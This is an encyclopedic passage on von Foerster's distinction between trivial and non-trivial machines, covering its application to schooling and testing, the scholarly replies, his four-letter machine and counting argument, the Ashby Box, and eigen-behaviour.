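### Later wordings and the debt to Turing

Von Foerster described the distinction more loosely to wider audiences. In the 1971 essay where he first accused schools of trivializing their pupils, he defined a trivial machine by a "one-to-one relationship" between input and output. In mathematics, a one-to-one relationship always gives different outputs for different inputs. The maze in his example is a trivial machine by the 1970 definition, but it is not one-to-one, because it returns the rat to the fork after either pain or pleasure.

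The essay also states that a non-trivial machine's previous output determines its input-output relationship. This is true of the pull-cord light, where the output reveals the state, but not of the rat. The rat's previous output is pain both when it returns to the fork after its first shock in state 1 and when it returns after a shock in state 4, yet it turns left in the first case and right in the second. The 1971 essay adds that the same input will "most likely" produce a different output later, which is also too strong, since a non-trivial machine may repeat itself for a long time. In the next paragraph von Foerster introduced internal states as an aid to understanding, but the definition requires them.

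Von Foerster gave a version closer to the mathematics in a lecture in Italy in April 1990, published as *Lethology* (von Foerster, 1997). He described a trivial machine as having one fixed rule and a non-trivial machine as having rules that change its rules, and called the latter "a machine within a machine". This restates the 1970 remark about becoming a different trivial machine, with each rule in the place of one F_z. It works well for the pull-cord light, where every pull changes the rule for the next step, but it is incomplete for the rat. A shock in state 1 brings the change of rule one shock closer without changing the rule, because the rat in state 2 still turns left at the fork. A list of the rat's two rules therefore also needs a count of shocks, which the concept of an internal state already includes.

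In the same lecture, von Foerster called the British mathematician Alan Turing "the inventor of the non-trivial machine". He cited Turing's work of 1936 on computable numbers, which introduced an imaginary machine with finitely many internal conditions and an unlimited tape. A closer match to the 1970 definition is an example that Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in 1950. A wheel turns by a third of a circle every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. Turing described it with two tables, one for the next state and one for the output:

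| Position of the wheel | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | dark |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | lit |

The wheel fits the definition of a non-trivial machine that von Foerster gave twenty years later. It is also another counterexample to the rule about redundant states. The lamp is dark in positions 1 and 2 whether the lever is on or off, so the two positions share an output function. But neither is redundant, because with the lever off, the lamp lights one second after position 2 and two seconds after position 1.

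Turing and von Foerster both compared their machines with the universe as the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had described it, in which an intelligence that knew the present state of every particle could calculate the whole future. Von Foerster joked that Laplace would be delighted to find that the universe was a trivial machine. Turing compared Laplace's universe with his wheel, whose future positions can all be calculated from its present position and the settings of the lever. Turing's comparison is better, because Laplace's intelligence has to know the present state of the particles and the laws of nature, just as someone predicting the wheel has to know its position and its tables. A trivial machine's next output can be predicted without knowing the machine's state.

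Turing thought that predicting the wheel was more feasible than predicting the universe. He wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow this way in machines that move between clearly separate states, so reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later.

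## The charge that schools trivialize people, and the replies

On 29 March 1971, von Foerster opened the Conference on World Affairs in Boulder, Colorado, with an address in which he accused schools of turning children into trivial machines. He published it as *Perception of the future and the future of perception* (1972). He repeated the charge in his 1990 Italian lecture *Lethology* and added a complaint about tests.

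The charge combines four claims that each need their own evidence: that tests reward a single wording of the right answer, that tests cannot reveal what goes on in a pupil's mind, that schooling reduces the variety of people's thinking, and that this reduction harms society.

### From toasters to pupils

In the Boulder address, von Foerster begins his argument with things people want to be predictable. A toaster should toast and a car should start. If the car fails to start one morning, perhaps because earlier trips have emptied the tank, its owner discovers that it has internal states and wants the problem fixed at once. Farmers want the same predictability from their fields. Von Foerster did not object to any of this, but he called trivialization "a dangerous panacea" when people apply it to themselves.

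His main example was the school. A child arrives there as a non-trivial machine, and nobody knows how she will answer a question. To succeed, she must learn to give the answers her teachers already have. If a teacher asks when Napoleon was born, "1769" is right but "Seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is wrong, although it gives the same year and relates it to another event. Von Foerster concluded that tests measure trivialization, and that a pupil with a perfect score is completely predictable, so society can safely admit her because she will cause no surprises or trouble.

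The comparison with cars does not explain why predictability should be good in a car but bad in a person. The argument needs another premise, such as that a car serves only its owner's purposes while a person has her own. Von Foerster came close to stating such a premise when he described a better society in which people would see one another as autonomous, non-trivial beings.

Von Foerster called a question "illegitimate" if its answer is already known and "legitimate" if it is not. He credited the idea to Herbert Brün, a German-born composer of electronic and computer music who taught at Illinois. A school that asked legitimate questions would have no list of right answers to check its pupils' answers against. Von Foerster predicted that a society with such schools would discover that education is a necessity, not a right or a privilege, that it consists in learning to ask legitimate questions,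 and that "A is better off when B is better off".

Whether a question is legitimate depends on who is asking and what they want to find out. A teacher who asks for Napoleon's date of birth knows the date but doesn't know whether the pupil does, so her question is legitimate only as a question about the pupil. When a pupil asks a librarian the same thing, it is legitimate as a question about both Napoleon and the librarian.

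In *Towards a non-trivializing education* (2015), Germán Ulises Bula, a philosopher in Bogotá, separates two kinds of research for a similar reason. *Original* research produces something new to the whole academic community, while *authentic* research pursues questions that people have framed for themselves and care about. A sixteen-year-old who investigates which career to follow won't discover anything new to humanity, but she doesn't know the answer when she starts. Villagers who work out how to get clean drinking water may find a solution that engineers already use elsewhere. On this reading, schools can ask legitimate questions every day without expecting children to make scientific discoveries.

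### The courses at Illinois

Von Foerster and Brün had tried something similar with their own students. In the late 1960s they taught a course at Illinois on heuristics, the study of how people find solutions to problems, and the students produced their own publication, *The Whole University Catalogue* (1969). In a later course, called "Cybernetics of Cybernetics", von Foerster's students compiled a large book on cybernetics, which was published under the same title in 1974.

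These assignments were legitimate questions in his sense, because nobody, including the teachers, knew beforehand what the publications would contain. Without an answer key, the teachers could judge the students' work only on its merits. The courses show that a university can teach this way, but they are weak evidence that schools could, since the students had already learned to read, write and argue, presumably from teachers who asked them many illegitimate questions.

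### The boy who answered 3 × 2 with 2 × 3

In *Lethology*, von Foerster contrasted trivialization with learning. As a pupil learns, she gains internal states, and the rules that connect them become richer. Trivialization is an "amputation of internal states" that blocks independent thought and rewards prescribed behaviour. A school that trivializes accepts "6" as the answer to "What is 2 × 3?" and rejects "an even number", "3 × 2" and "my age".

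One of these answers came from a family von Foerster had visited. Their six-year-old son came home from school half an hour late and in tears. His teacher had asked him what 3 × 2 was, and he had said 2 × 3. The class laughed, and the teacher put him in the corner for giving "a fresh answer". Von Foerster told the boy he thought the answer was correct and asked whether he could prove it. The boy drew three columns of two dots each and said this was 3 × 2. Then he turned the paper ninety degrees, so that it showed two columns of three dots, and said this was 2 × 3.

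Turning the paper doesn't change the number of dots, whichever two whole numbers are multiplied. This proves the commutative law of multiplication, which states that the order of the factors makes no difference. Von Foerster remarked that the teacher had apparently not recognized the law's importance and that the boy's proof would make a good teaching aid.

He also blamed a lack of curiosity about learning. A draft California science curriculum published in 1989 was almost 200 pages long but, according to von Foerster, did not contain a single sentence on how students learn or what happens in their minds. He thought that nobody could say what happens inside us when we learn, and that educators who overlooked this ignorance were likely to confuse learning with trivialization.

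### One accepted wording

The Napoleon example is a sound objection to marking that accepts only the expected form of an answer. The rejected answer identifies the year exactly, so a teacher testing whether the pupil can date Napoleon's birth has no reason to mark it wrong. But she can keep the test and accept any answer that identifies the year.

The answers to 2 × 3 are less convincing. "An even number" is true, but it is also true of 2 × 4, so it would not tell a teacher whether the pupil can multiply. "My age" is correct for a six-year-old and wrong a year later. "3 × 2" is correct, but a child could produce it by swapping the numbers without knowing that either product is six. The boy's drawing in the story showed that he understood much more than that. His teacher would have found out if she had asked him to explain instead of sending him to the corner.

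Requiring one wording lets examiners mark quickly and protects pupils from markers who disagree about unusual answers. These advantages matter most when thousands of pupils take the same examination, and least when one teacher is talking to one child. Both of von Foerster's examples look like one-to-one conversations, in which the teacher could easily have asked another question.

### What a test can find out

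In the *Lethology* lecture, von Foerster concluded that "tests test tests" and that examinations examine the examiner. He argued that tests cannot establish how a pupil's mind works, because analysis cannot determine the workings of a non-trivial machine. If tests are instead meant to measure how successfully a school has trivialized its pupils, the results reflect on the school and its tests.

Most tests have a more modest purpose than either of these, which is to find out whether a pupil can do a particular thing. Suppose a teacher picks ten questions at random from the hundred products in the multiplication table up to 10 × 10. A pupil who knows only half the table, and doesn't guess, has less than one chance in a thousand of answering all ten correctly. The teacher can therefore be fairly confident that a pupil with ten right answers knows most of the table, although she has learned nothing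 about how the pupil's mind produces them. Von Foerster relied on the same kind of evidence when he asked the boy for a proof, watched the result and concluded that the boy understood multiplication.

Von Foerster's two accounts of tests also conflict. In 1971, he treated a perfect score as a sign of perfect trivialization. But if, as he also held, tests cannot reveal a pupil's internal workings, they cannot show that she has lost any. A pupil who writes "1769" may know that this was seven years before the Declaration of Independence and have chosen the answer the examiner wanted. Her score shows only that she was predictable in that test. The examiner would have to ask questions that call for other answers to find out whether she can also answer in other ways.

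A more serious difficulty is that an inference from a test may hold only for questions of the same form. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife in Brazil. Researchers posing as customers asked what various purchases would cost. One 12-year-old, asked for ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, worked out the price of three, added that amount twice more, and then added the price of one coconut to reach 350. The children answered 98% of such questions correctly. The researchers later gave them arithmetic with the same numbers, and they got 74% right when it was set as word problems and 37% right when it was set as bare sums such as 35 × 10.

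Banerjee, Bhattacharjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same gap on a much larger scale in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025). They surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all handled complicated sales correctly, but they failed at abstract sums that were no harder. The researchers also tested 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. These pupils did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

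A school that tested only with abstract sums would badly underestimate the market children, so these results support von Foerster's warning against judging a mind by a score. They also limit what his claim implies, because the researchers found out what the market children could do by testing them in a second way. The schoolchildren fit his description of pupils who give the expected answer to the expected question but fail when its form changes.

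Taking a test can also change the pupil. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had university students read short prose passages. The students then either reread a passage or tried to write down what they remembered of it, without being told how well they had done. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled more, 81% against 75%. After a week, those who had taken the recall test remembered more, 56% against 42%. In von Foerster's terms, a test is one of the inputs that alter a pupil's internal state, so it may do more than record or reward predictable answers.

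Von Foerster was more convincing when he observed that studying exams in order to pass them is different from studying the subject. Bula calls the general problem "Gorgias's disease", after the dialogue in which Plato compares cosmetics, which give the appearance of beauty, with gymnastics, which produces real beauty. His example is Colciencias, the Colombian government's research agency, which scored research groups partly on how often their members published together. According to Bula, academics responded by adding one another's names to papers written by one person.

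In schools, the effect of testing depends on the test. *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (Au, 2007) reviewed 49 qualitative studies of classrooms where test results had serious consequences. The tests usually led teachers to concentrate on the tested subjects, break knowledge into pieces that matched the test and do more of the talking. In a significant minority of cases, they led teachers to cover more, connect different parts of a subject and have pupils work together. This variation suggests that trivialization results from what a test is designed to reward rather than from testing itself.

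### Can a school make a pupil predictable?

Niklas Luhmann adopted von Foerster's distinction but doubted that schools could trivialize people, as von Foerster accused them of doing. In 1979, he and the educationalist Karl Eberhard Schorr argued that education has a "technology deficit", meaning that it lacks a dependable connection between what a teacher does and what a pupil learns.

Baraldi and Corsi (2017) explain in *Niklas Luhmann* that teaching has to follow a sequence, and that planning one makes sense only if the teacher can expect each step to have its effect and can easily spot what went wrong when it does not. Classrooms rarely meet these conditions. A lesson may fail because of the teacher, the class size, the room or the choice between a blackboard and a multimedia screen, and each of these has many other effects. Teacher and pupils also constantly react to one another. After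 a bad lesson, a teacher therefore cannot be sure that she did anything wrong.

Luhmann (1991), in *Das Kind als Medium der Erziehung* ("The Child as the Medium of Education"), traced the deficit to the pupils' minds. Whether a pupil grins or calculates, the teacher can respond with praise or blame but cannot specify the thoughts that follow. Citing von Foerster, Luhmann explained that this is because pupils are not trivial machines, since their own thinking changes them from moment to moment. A teacher who tries to control them according to a plan has to keep reacting to what they do, and in that sense they control her too.

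Schools nevertheless treat knowledge as something a pupil has, keeps and can apply correctly when the occasion arises. Luhmann thought this amounted to wanting children to be trivial machines. In his view, the wish served a social demand for reliability, because only trivial machines are reliable. But he insisted that children are not trivial machines and cannot become them.

If Luhmann is right, schools cannot amputate internal states, and von Foerster's charge has to change. A school might still waste a pupil's time, or teach her to hide every answer except the expected one. Either would harm her, but she would remain as non-trivial as before, and a different teacher or question might bring out her other answers.

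Luhmann's conclusion is too strong if it means that no part of a person's behaviour can become trivial. Most adults have answered "six" to "What is 2 × 3?" since childhood and will go on doing so, whatever else happens to them. They behave like trivial machines on that question but remain unpredictable in conversation. A fixed answer to one question may even make changing answers to others possible, since a pupil who has to work out 2 × 3 each time will struggle with long division.

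The deficit thesis has had a lasting influence on German educational research, but Arnold and Nittel reject it "vehemently", partly with arguments from systems theory itself. *The Impossibility and Necessity of Causality in Niklas Luhmann's Theory of Education* (2023) points out that, on Luhmann's account, teaching cannot determine what a pupil learns, yet nobody can work as a teacher without believing that teaching has some causal connection with learning.

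Statistics can ease this tension. A teaching method may raise the average result of a large group without determining any one student's result. Researchers can then establish that the method works, even though a teacher still cannot predict how a particular lesson will affect a particular child.

### Does teaching narrow what children try?

The best-known experiment on the narrowing effect of teaching appears in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2011), by Bonawitz, Shafto, Gweon and colleagues. They gave a toy made of tubes to 85 preschool children, one at a time. The toy had four features: a tube that squeaked when pulled out, a hidden button that worked a light, a part that played notes, and another part with a mirror inside.

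The children were introduced to the toy in one of four ways. Some watched an adult say she would show them how it worked and then make it squeak. Others saw the same lesson, but the adult broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had to attend to something else. A third group saw an adult who seemed not to know the toy make it squeak by accident. The last group saw no demonstration. Each child then played with the toy alone for as long as they liked.

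Children who had received the complete lesson focused almost entirely on the squeaker and discovered fewer of the toy's other functions. The other three groups, including the children whose lesson had been cut short, explored more widely. Every group except the last group had seen the toy squeak, so seeing it squeak could not alone explain the difference.

The researchers explained the result as a reasonable inference from what the teacher left out. Suppose a child initially thinks the toy is equally likely to do one thing or several. Suppose also that a knowledgeable teacher would always stop after one function if there were only one, but would stop there only one time in ten if there were more. After the lesson, the child should raise the probability that the toy does nothing else from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. An adult who discovers the squeak by accident gives the child no evidence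 about other functions, because she wouldn't know about them even if they existed. An interrupted lesson gives little evidence, because the teacher might have been about to continue.

A second experiment supported this explanation. Children also explored less after overhearing another child being given the lesson, but not after watching an adult receive it. A child can assume that another child needs to be told the same things, but an adult may already know the rest.

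The experiment supports only von Foerster's claim about variety of thought, and only over a few minutes with a single toy. It does not show that children lose any ability to explore. Their behaviour also depended on what they had just seen and how they interpreted it, as one would expect of non-trivial machines. The interrupted lesson suggests that a teacher can easily remove children's reason to stop looking by telling them she has shown only one of the things the toy does.

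Children tend to learn less when they are left to discover everything for themselves. Alfieri, Brooks, Aldrich and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, combined the results of 164 studies. In 580 comparisons, learners who received explicit instruction did better than those who had to discover the material unaided, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen learner who received explicit instruction would outscore one who didn't about 61% of the time. The paper also examined *guided* discovery, in which learners explore with feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain their reasoning. In a further 360 comparisons, this approach did better than other forms of instruction by 0.30 standard deviations.

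These averages are evidence against the strongest version of the technology deficit, since the choice of method makes a repeatable difference. Luhmann's point still holds to the extent that the less effective method comes out ahead in 39% of pairs. The figures are less decisive against von Foerster. The studies measured learning largely through tests, and he would have replied that if test scores measure trivialization, explicit instruction will naturally raise them.

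Klahr and Nigam's *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004) is harder to dismiss in this way, because it examined what children could do with their knowledge afterwards. It compared two ways for third- and fourth-graders to learn to design fair experiments with balls and ramps, in which only one thing varies at a time. Half received explanations and examples, and the other half worked with the ramps unaided. Of the 52 children in each group who could not do this beforehand, 40 mastered it with direct teaching and 12 by discovery.

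About a week later, all the children judged science posters made by other pupils, a task nobody had taught them. Those who had learned the method from a teacher criticized the posters as well as those who had discovered it. Direct teaching had therefore enabled more children to find faults in other people's work, an ability that hardly fits von Foerster's idea of a trivial machine. However, the result concerns one skill with a correct method, and might not extend to subjects where people disagree about which method to use.

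The physicist and historian of science Thomas Kuhn defended conventional training more generally in *The Essential Tension*, a 1959 lecture to a conference on scientific talent. Other speakers had stressed *divergent* thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. Kuhn agreed that scientific revolutions require it, but he observed that students of the natural sciences learn mainly from textbooks, by solving problems whose answers are known, and seldom meet rival approaches. Yet this rigid education, he said, had accompanied an extraordinary record of innovation. He thought this was because researchers who share a tradition can pursue it in great detail, and only someone who knows exactly what to expect will recognize a result that does not fit.

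The boy's proof illustrates Kuhn's point, because the boy could give it only after learning what "3 × 2" conventionally means, and von Foerster could follow it because he had learned the same thing. Luhmann made a related point in his article, suggesting that schools now aim to develop the ability to learn. He compared their task to a child's learning to walk or read, which opens up possibilities that nobody has specified in advance. Readers of English must all respond to the letters in much the same way, but this does not determine what they will read or what they will think of it.

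Kuhn's argument does not show how much uniform training is enough. He had no comparison group, and the sciences he described might have been even more inventive if scientists had been educated differently. International tests offer a rough comparison. In *PISA 2022 Results*, the OECD (2024) reported how 15-year-olds in more than 60 countries and economies performed on tasks such as coming up with several different ideas for a story. Students earned credit for ideas that differed from one another or that few other students had. Singapore had the highest average, 41 points out of 60, compared with 33 for the OECD countries. It also had the highest average in mathematics.

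If students had to lose divergent thinking to succeed in conventional tests, one would expect the opposite pattern. The comparison cannot show that Singapore's examinations improve its students' creativity, because countries also differ in wealth and much else. The creativity test is also timed and marked with a scoring guide, and students know that the examiner wants unusual answers, so they can learn to supply them.

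### Does society need surprising people?

None of these experiments measured effects on a whole society, and von Foerster offered no evidence of such effects in the Boulder address. Bula argues that if a society's worst problems come from its system working as designed, doing the same things better will not solve them, so the society needs people who will do something different, which trivial machines cannot do. He also gives a reason not to trivialize people that would hold even in a society without problems: people with more varied internal states have more varied perceptions and ideas, and so lead more interesting lives.

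Bula illustrates the danger with Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps and said at his trial that he would have been more ashamed of disobeying orders than of what he had done. Bula calls Eichmann a rather trivial machine where obedience was concerned. But a person who would refuse such an order every time is just as predictable as one who would always obey it. Eichmann was dangerous because he could be relied on to carry out such orders. The example is therefore a good reason to teach people to judge orders, but not to value unpredictability for its own sake.

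Bula would keep some tests. Central authorities would set minimum standards and check that every school and pupil met them, with a pass mark of perhaps 95% and no ranking. For example, a government would test whether medical schools turn out competent doctors. Beyond the minimum, schools and pupils would evaluate themselves by their own criteria, and because these would differ, nobody could rank the results. Bula says that what institutions usually call self-evaluation does not deserve the name, because someone else sets the criteria. As an example of needless control, he describes a teacher who assigns fifty long-division exercises and penalizes pupils who understood the method after two.

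The proposal answers the complaint that tests reward a single wording by limiting such tests to matters where a predictable answer is wanted. It also accepts much of Luhmann's remark about reliability, since patients want their doctors to calculate a dose the same way every time. Its weak point is the freedom it allows above the minimum, because pupils who choose their own criteria may choose ones they already meet, and beginners often cannot know which skills they will need later. Without rankings, parents and employers would have to rely on what Bula calls the court of public opinion, where old and famous schools have an advantage that may have little to do with their teaching.

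Bula also puts more trust in unaided learning than the evidence supports. He cites Sugata Mitra's "hole in the wall" experiments, in which children in public places taught themselves and one another to use computers, and says the results can be comparable to those of formal schooling. In the comparisons that Alfieri and colleagues collected, learners without help usually did worse, while those who explored with guidance did best. This supports keeping Bula's open questions but having a teacher help pupils answer them.

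His most useful example is a bus driver whose passenger goes into labour. Passengers normally need the driver to follow the same route and make the same stops, as a trivial machine would, but now the driver must decide whether to leave the route for a nearby hospital. Bula thinks drivers are more likely to exercise judgement if their employer has made it clear that such decisions are theirs to make. A driver who had never learned the route would be no better prepared for the emergency, and might not know where the hospital was.

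## The four-letter machine and the argument from large numbers, 1990–1993

Von Foerster's claim that tests cannot reveal how a pupil's mind works depends on an argument from earlier in the same 1990 lecture. He named the lecture *Lethology* after Lethe, the river of forgetting in Greek myth, because he wanted a word for a theory of what we cannot know. In the lecture, he designed a small machine that takes in one letter and gives out another, then counted how many different machines an observer without the plans would have to consider.

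### A machine that changes its own rule

The machine's only inputs and outputs are the letters A, B, C and D. At any moment it follows one rule, which assigns an output to each input and never uses the same output twice. There are 24 such rules. Von Foerster called them anagrams, numbered them, and picked numbers 10, 17, 19 and 24 for his machine. Each letter it receives also determines which rule it will follow next. In the table, each cell gives the output and then the next rule:

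| Input | Under rule 10 | Under rule 17 | Under rule 19 | Under rule 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, then 10 | C, then 17 | D, then 19 | D, then 24 |
| B | C, then 17 | D, then 19 | A, then 24 | C, then 10 |
| C | D, then 19 | A, then 24 | B, then 10 | B, then 17 |
| D | A, then 24 | B, then 10 | C, then 17 | A, then 19 |

(The printed lecture labels the first row B by mistake.)

The current rule is the machine's internal state. If the machine kept to rule 10 for ever, it would be trivial, and an observer could identify it by trying each of the four letters once. But suppose it starts in rule 10 and someone types ABCDABCD:

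| Input | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 10 | 10 | 17 | 24 | 19 | 19 | 24 | 17 |
| Output | B | C | A | A | D | A | B | B |

The first A produces B and the second produces D. The last letter returns the machine to rule 10, so retyping the eight letters would produce BCAADABB again.

The table follows a pattern that isn't obvious at first, and anyone who knows it can rebuild all sixteen cells from memory. An input of A leaves the rule unchanged, while B, C and D move the machine one, two and three columns to the right, returning to the first column after the last. Rules 10, 17 and 19 move each letter one, two or three places forward in the alphabet, with A following D. Rule 24 reverses the alphabet.

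Von Foerster acknowledged that the table makes it trivial to work out any sequence of outputs. He called the machine non-trivial because someone who doesn't have the table must find it by experiment.

### Counting the candidates

He said it would be wise to estimate the effort before starting such an experiment. He did so by counting the machines the observer would have to tell apart in each of three cases.

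In the first, the observer knows that the machine has four letters and exactly four rules. Von Foerster put the number of possible machines at 4¹⁶, or 4,294,967,296. A computer that tested a million of them per second would finish in about 72 minutes.

In the second case, the observer does not know how many rules the machine uses, only that each rule gives different outputs for different inputs. All 24 anagrams are then possible, and von Foerster's count rises to 4⁹⁶, about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷. If the same computer had been running for 20 billion years, his upper limit for the age of the universe, it would have tested about one in every 10³⁴ candidates.

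In the third case, the observer cannot even assume that different inputs give different outputs. A rule may then assign any of the four letters to each input, so there are 256 possible rules, and the count becomes 4¹⁰²⁴. Von Foerster gave this as about 5 × 10⁶¹⁶. The correct value is 3.2 × 10⁶¹⁶, but the difference does not affect his argument.

He concluded that the identification problem is *transcomputational*, meaning it requires more computation than any physically possible computer could perform. He translated this into everyday language as "it can't be done!"

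He then argued that the problem is unsolvable in principle, so better computers or better theory would not help. He cited Gill's textbook for a proof that no finite series of experiments can identify certain machines. This conclusion does not apply to his own machine in the first case, because the observer knows how many rules it has, no two of them are alike, and typing B repeatedly takes the machine through all four. Moore had proved that a finite experiment is enough under these conditions.

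### What the formula leaves out

In an appendix to the lecture, von Foerster gave the formula behind these figures. The number of machines with S internal states, X inputs and Y outputs is supposed to be

Y^(SX).

The output table of such a machine has S × X cells, each of which can hold any of Y outputs. The formula therefore counts possible output tables and ignores the next-state table. That count does not fit the problem von Foerster described. If the rules are the 24 anagrams, their outputs are already fixed, and the observer has to find what he called the program, which selects the next rule. The program has 96 cells, each of which can hold any of 24 rules, so there are 24⁹⁶ possible programs. With 256 rules, there are 256¹⁰²⁴.

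| Rules available | Von Foerster's count | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,294,967,296 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 24 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | about 3 × 10¹³² |
| 256 | 5 × 10⁶¹⁶ | about 10²⁴⁶⁶ |

The first row agrees only because the machine happens to have as many rules as letters. That figure also assumes the observer knows which four rules the machine uses. If she knows only that they are four of the 24 anagrams, there are 10,626 possible sets of rules and about 4.6 × 10¹³ candidates. The computer would then need nearly a year and a half instead of 72 minutes.

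If neither table is known, each cell can hold any combination of an output and a next state, so there are (SY)^(SX) possible machines. For four inputs, four outputs and four states, this is 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Some of these machines differ only in the names of their states. Without these duplicates, the total is a little under 10¹⁸.

The corrections make the numbers larger, so they do not weaken von Foerster's conclusion. But even the corrected counts assume that a machine has at most one state for each rule. The rat in the maze, with eight states and two rules, violates that assumption. Without the assumption, an observer in the second or third case has no upper limit on the number of states or candidates.

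Von Foerster repeated the argument in his lecture for Luhmann in Bielefeld in February 1993, but was more careful about what he was proving. He said he would demonstrate only "an easier version", that all the time in the universe would not be enough to solve the analytical problem, and not that the problem is unsolvable in principle. The Bielefeld list for non-trivial machines includes "analytically determinable", which is a misprint, as the 1990 lecture has "analytically undeterminable" at the same point.

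In Bielefeld he also used the numbers against researchers in artificial intelligence who said they would soon discover how the brain works. He suggested that if a machine with four letters cannot be analysed, trying to analyse a brain with more than ten billion neurons must be hopeless. The comparison is unfair to them, because his counts apply to an observer who sees only inputs and outputs, and a physiologist can also examine the neurons.

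### The Ashby Box

Von Foerster told his Bielefeld audience that Ashby had once built a real machine of this kind, with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. Ashby gave it to graduate students who wanted to work with him and told them to find out by morning how it worked. Von Foerster, who often stayed at the laboratory until two or three in the morning, saw them filling in tables and advised them to give up, but they said they almost had it. At six they were still there, "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities, and they relaxed.

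The device, known as the Ashby Box, still exists and is now in the archives of the University of Illinois. Thomas Fischer and Andrei Cretu describe it in a chapter of *Frictions* (2023), edited by Gómez-Venegas. It is an aluminium box with two switches and two lamps. Each switch can be up or down and each lamp on or off, which gives the four inputs and four outputs. When someone flicks a switch, the box rumbles and the lamps change in a way that is very hard to predict. Its label reads "Ashby's Elementary NTM", for "non-trivial machine". Fischer and Cretu think that von Foerster probably attached the label and that the box inspired his concept. Its last keeper, Ricardo Uribe, said that only he was allowed to open the box, which he did when it needed oil.

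Most accounts of the box's difficulty come from von Foerster and people close to him. The historian Jan Müggenburg writes in *Lively Artifacts* (2013) that the students' assignment proved impossible, relying on a 1997 interview with von Foerster. The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby recalls in *Anecdotes* (2013) that Ashby himself spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work the box out. That would be strange if Ashby had its wiring diagram in front of him, but less so if he had wired it at random, as he had wired parts of an earlier machine, the homeostat, from a table of random numbers.

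The figure of 10¹²⁶ does not match von Foerster's description. A machine with four inputs, four outputs and four states has at most 16¹⁶, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible pairs of tables. Either the box has more than four states, or someone miscalculated or misremembered the figure.

Fischer and Cretu assumed the figure was roughly right and worked backwards from it. At any moment, a machine with four inputs and four outputs follows one of 256 output rules. If it has 52 states and each state can have any of those rules, there are 256⁵² possibilities, or about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵. With 53 states, there are about 4.3 × 10¹²⁷. The number 52 caught their attention because telephone exchanges used a rotary switch with 52 positions, and Ashby had used rotary switches of this type in the homeostat.

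They built two working versions from such parts, one with 52 positions and the other with 26. Each position has its own output rule, which they chose at random from the 256. Flicking either switch moves the rotor forward by one position, so the internal state is a count of earlier moves that restarts after a full turn. Every box of this design has the same next-state rule, so only the output tables can differ. Von Foerster's formula Y^(SX) therefore applies, and it gives 256⁵² for the 52-position version.

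Using these versions felt much like using the original, which Fischer had tried in 2008. He and Cretu found them unpredictable, though at times they briefly and wrongly thought they had understood the pattern. The lamps also flickered during a change of state, as they often do in the original. These similarities suggest that the versions work like the original, but boxes with different mechanisms can behave alike to a casual user. Fischer and Cretu chose not to open the original to check, out of respect for Ashby's purpose and the wishes of the box's keepers.

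They calculate that predicting the 52-position version completely would take almost 422 bits of information: 416 for the output rules and about 6 for the rotor's starting position. An experimenter who knew the design could collect the 416 bits two at a time by reading the two lamps after each of 208 well-chosen moves. Ashby's students did not know the design, so their failure shows that capable people can spend a night on a simple-looking box without working it out, but not that people who knew more about its construction would also fail.

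In a later account that Fischer and Cretu quote, von Foerster drew the broader conclusion that it was "absolutely impossible" to analyse a path-dependent system, and said that nobody could crack the code of Ashby's machine. The pull-cord light is a counterexample to the broader claim because it is path-dependent but easy to identify.

Cretu took a more optimistic view of machines like the box. In *Learning the Ashby Box* (2019), he set out an algorithm that aims to gain and keep control of such a machine by interacting with it and rebuilding its own function in response. Controlling a machine is different from recovering its tables, because a person can learn which moves produce a wanted pattern of lamps without being able to predict the result of every other move.

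Fischer later worked with Hengjie Li on a hand-held version, which has two switches, two small lights and a microcontroller in place of the rotary switch. Xu and Bacon (2025), in *The Ashby Box as Situated Object within Context*, explain that Fischer and Li wanted to offer the experience to people who cannot visit the original. Xu and Bacon also ask how to judge whether the new device succeeds, and suggest studying the people who use it. Such a study could also give better evidence than the story of the sleepless students about how far people get, how long they take and which hints help them.

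### Feeding the output back

Von Foerster asked what observers can know about a non-trivial machine if they cannot discover how it works. He answered by connecting the machine's output to its input, so that each letter it produces becomes the next letter it receives. He called a system *closed* if the results of each operation start the next one.

Suppose the four-letter machine receives an A while in rule 10, written A/10. The table gives B as the output and 10 as the next rule, so the machine goes to B/10. It then goes through C/17, A/24, D/24, A/19 and D/19 before returning to C/17, so it repeats the letters CADAD indefinitely.

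Von Foerster called such a pattern an *eigen-behaviour*, after the mathematical term eigenvalue, which he used for a value that an operation leaves unchanged (*eigen* is German for "own"). In the Bielefeld lecture, he used a calculator's square-root key as an example. Starting from 16 and pressing the key repeatedly gives 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on towards 1, which is its own square root. Any other positive number also leads to 1. Zero is its own square root too, but the slightest positive deviation from it leads to 1.

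In the 1990 lecture he also tried starting the machine at C/24. It went to B/17 and D/19 and then repeated CADAD. He counted three steps before the cycle, but D/19 is already part of it, so there are only two. He left it to "the curious" to find out whether the machine has any other eigen-behaviour.

It has none. There are only sixteen starting points, one for each combination of letter and rule, and the table shows where each of them leads:

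| Steps before the cycle | Starting points |
|---|---|
| 0 | C/17, A/24, D/24, A/19, D/19 |
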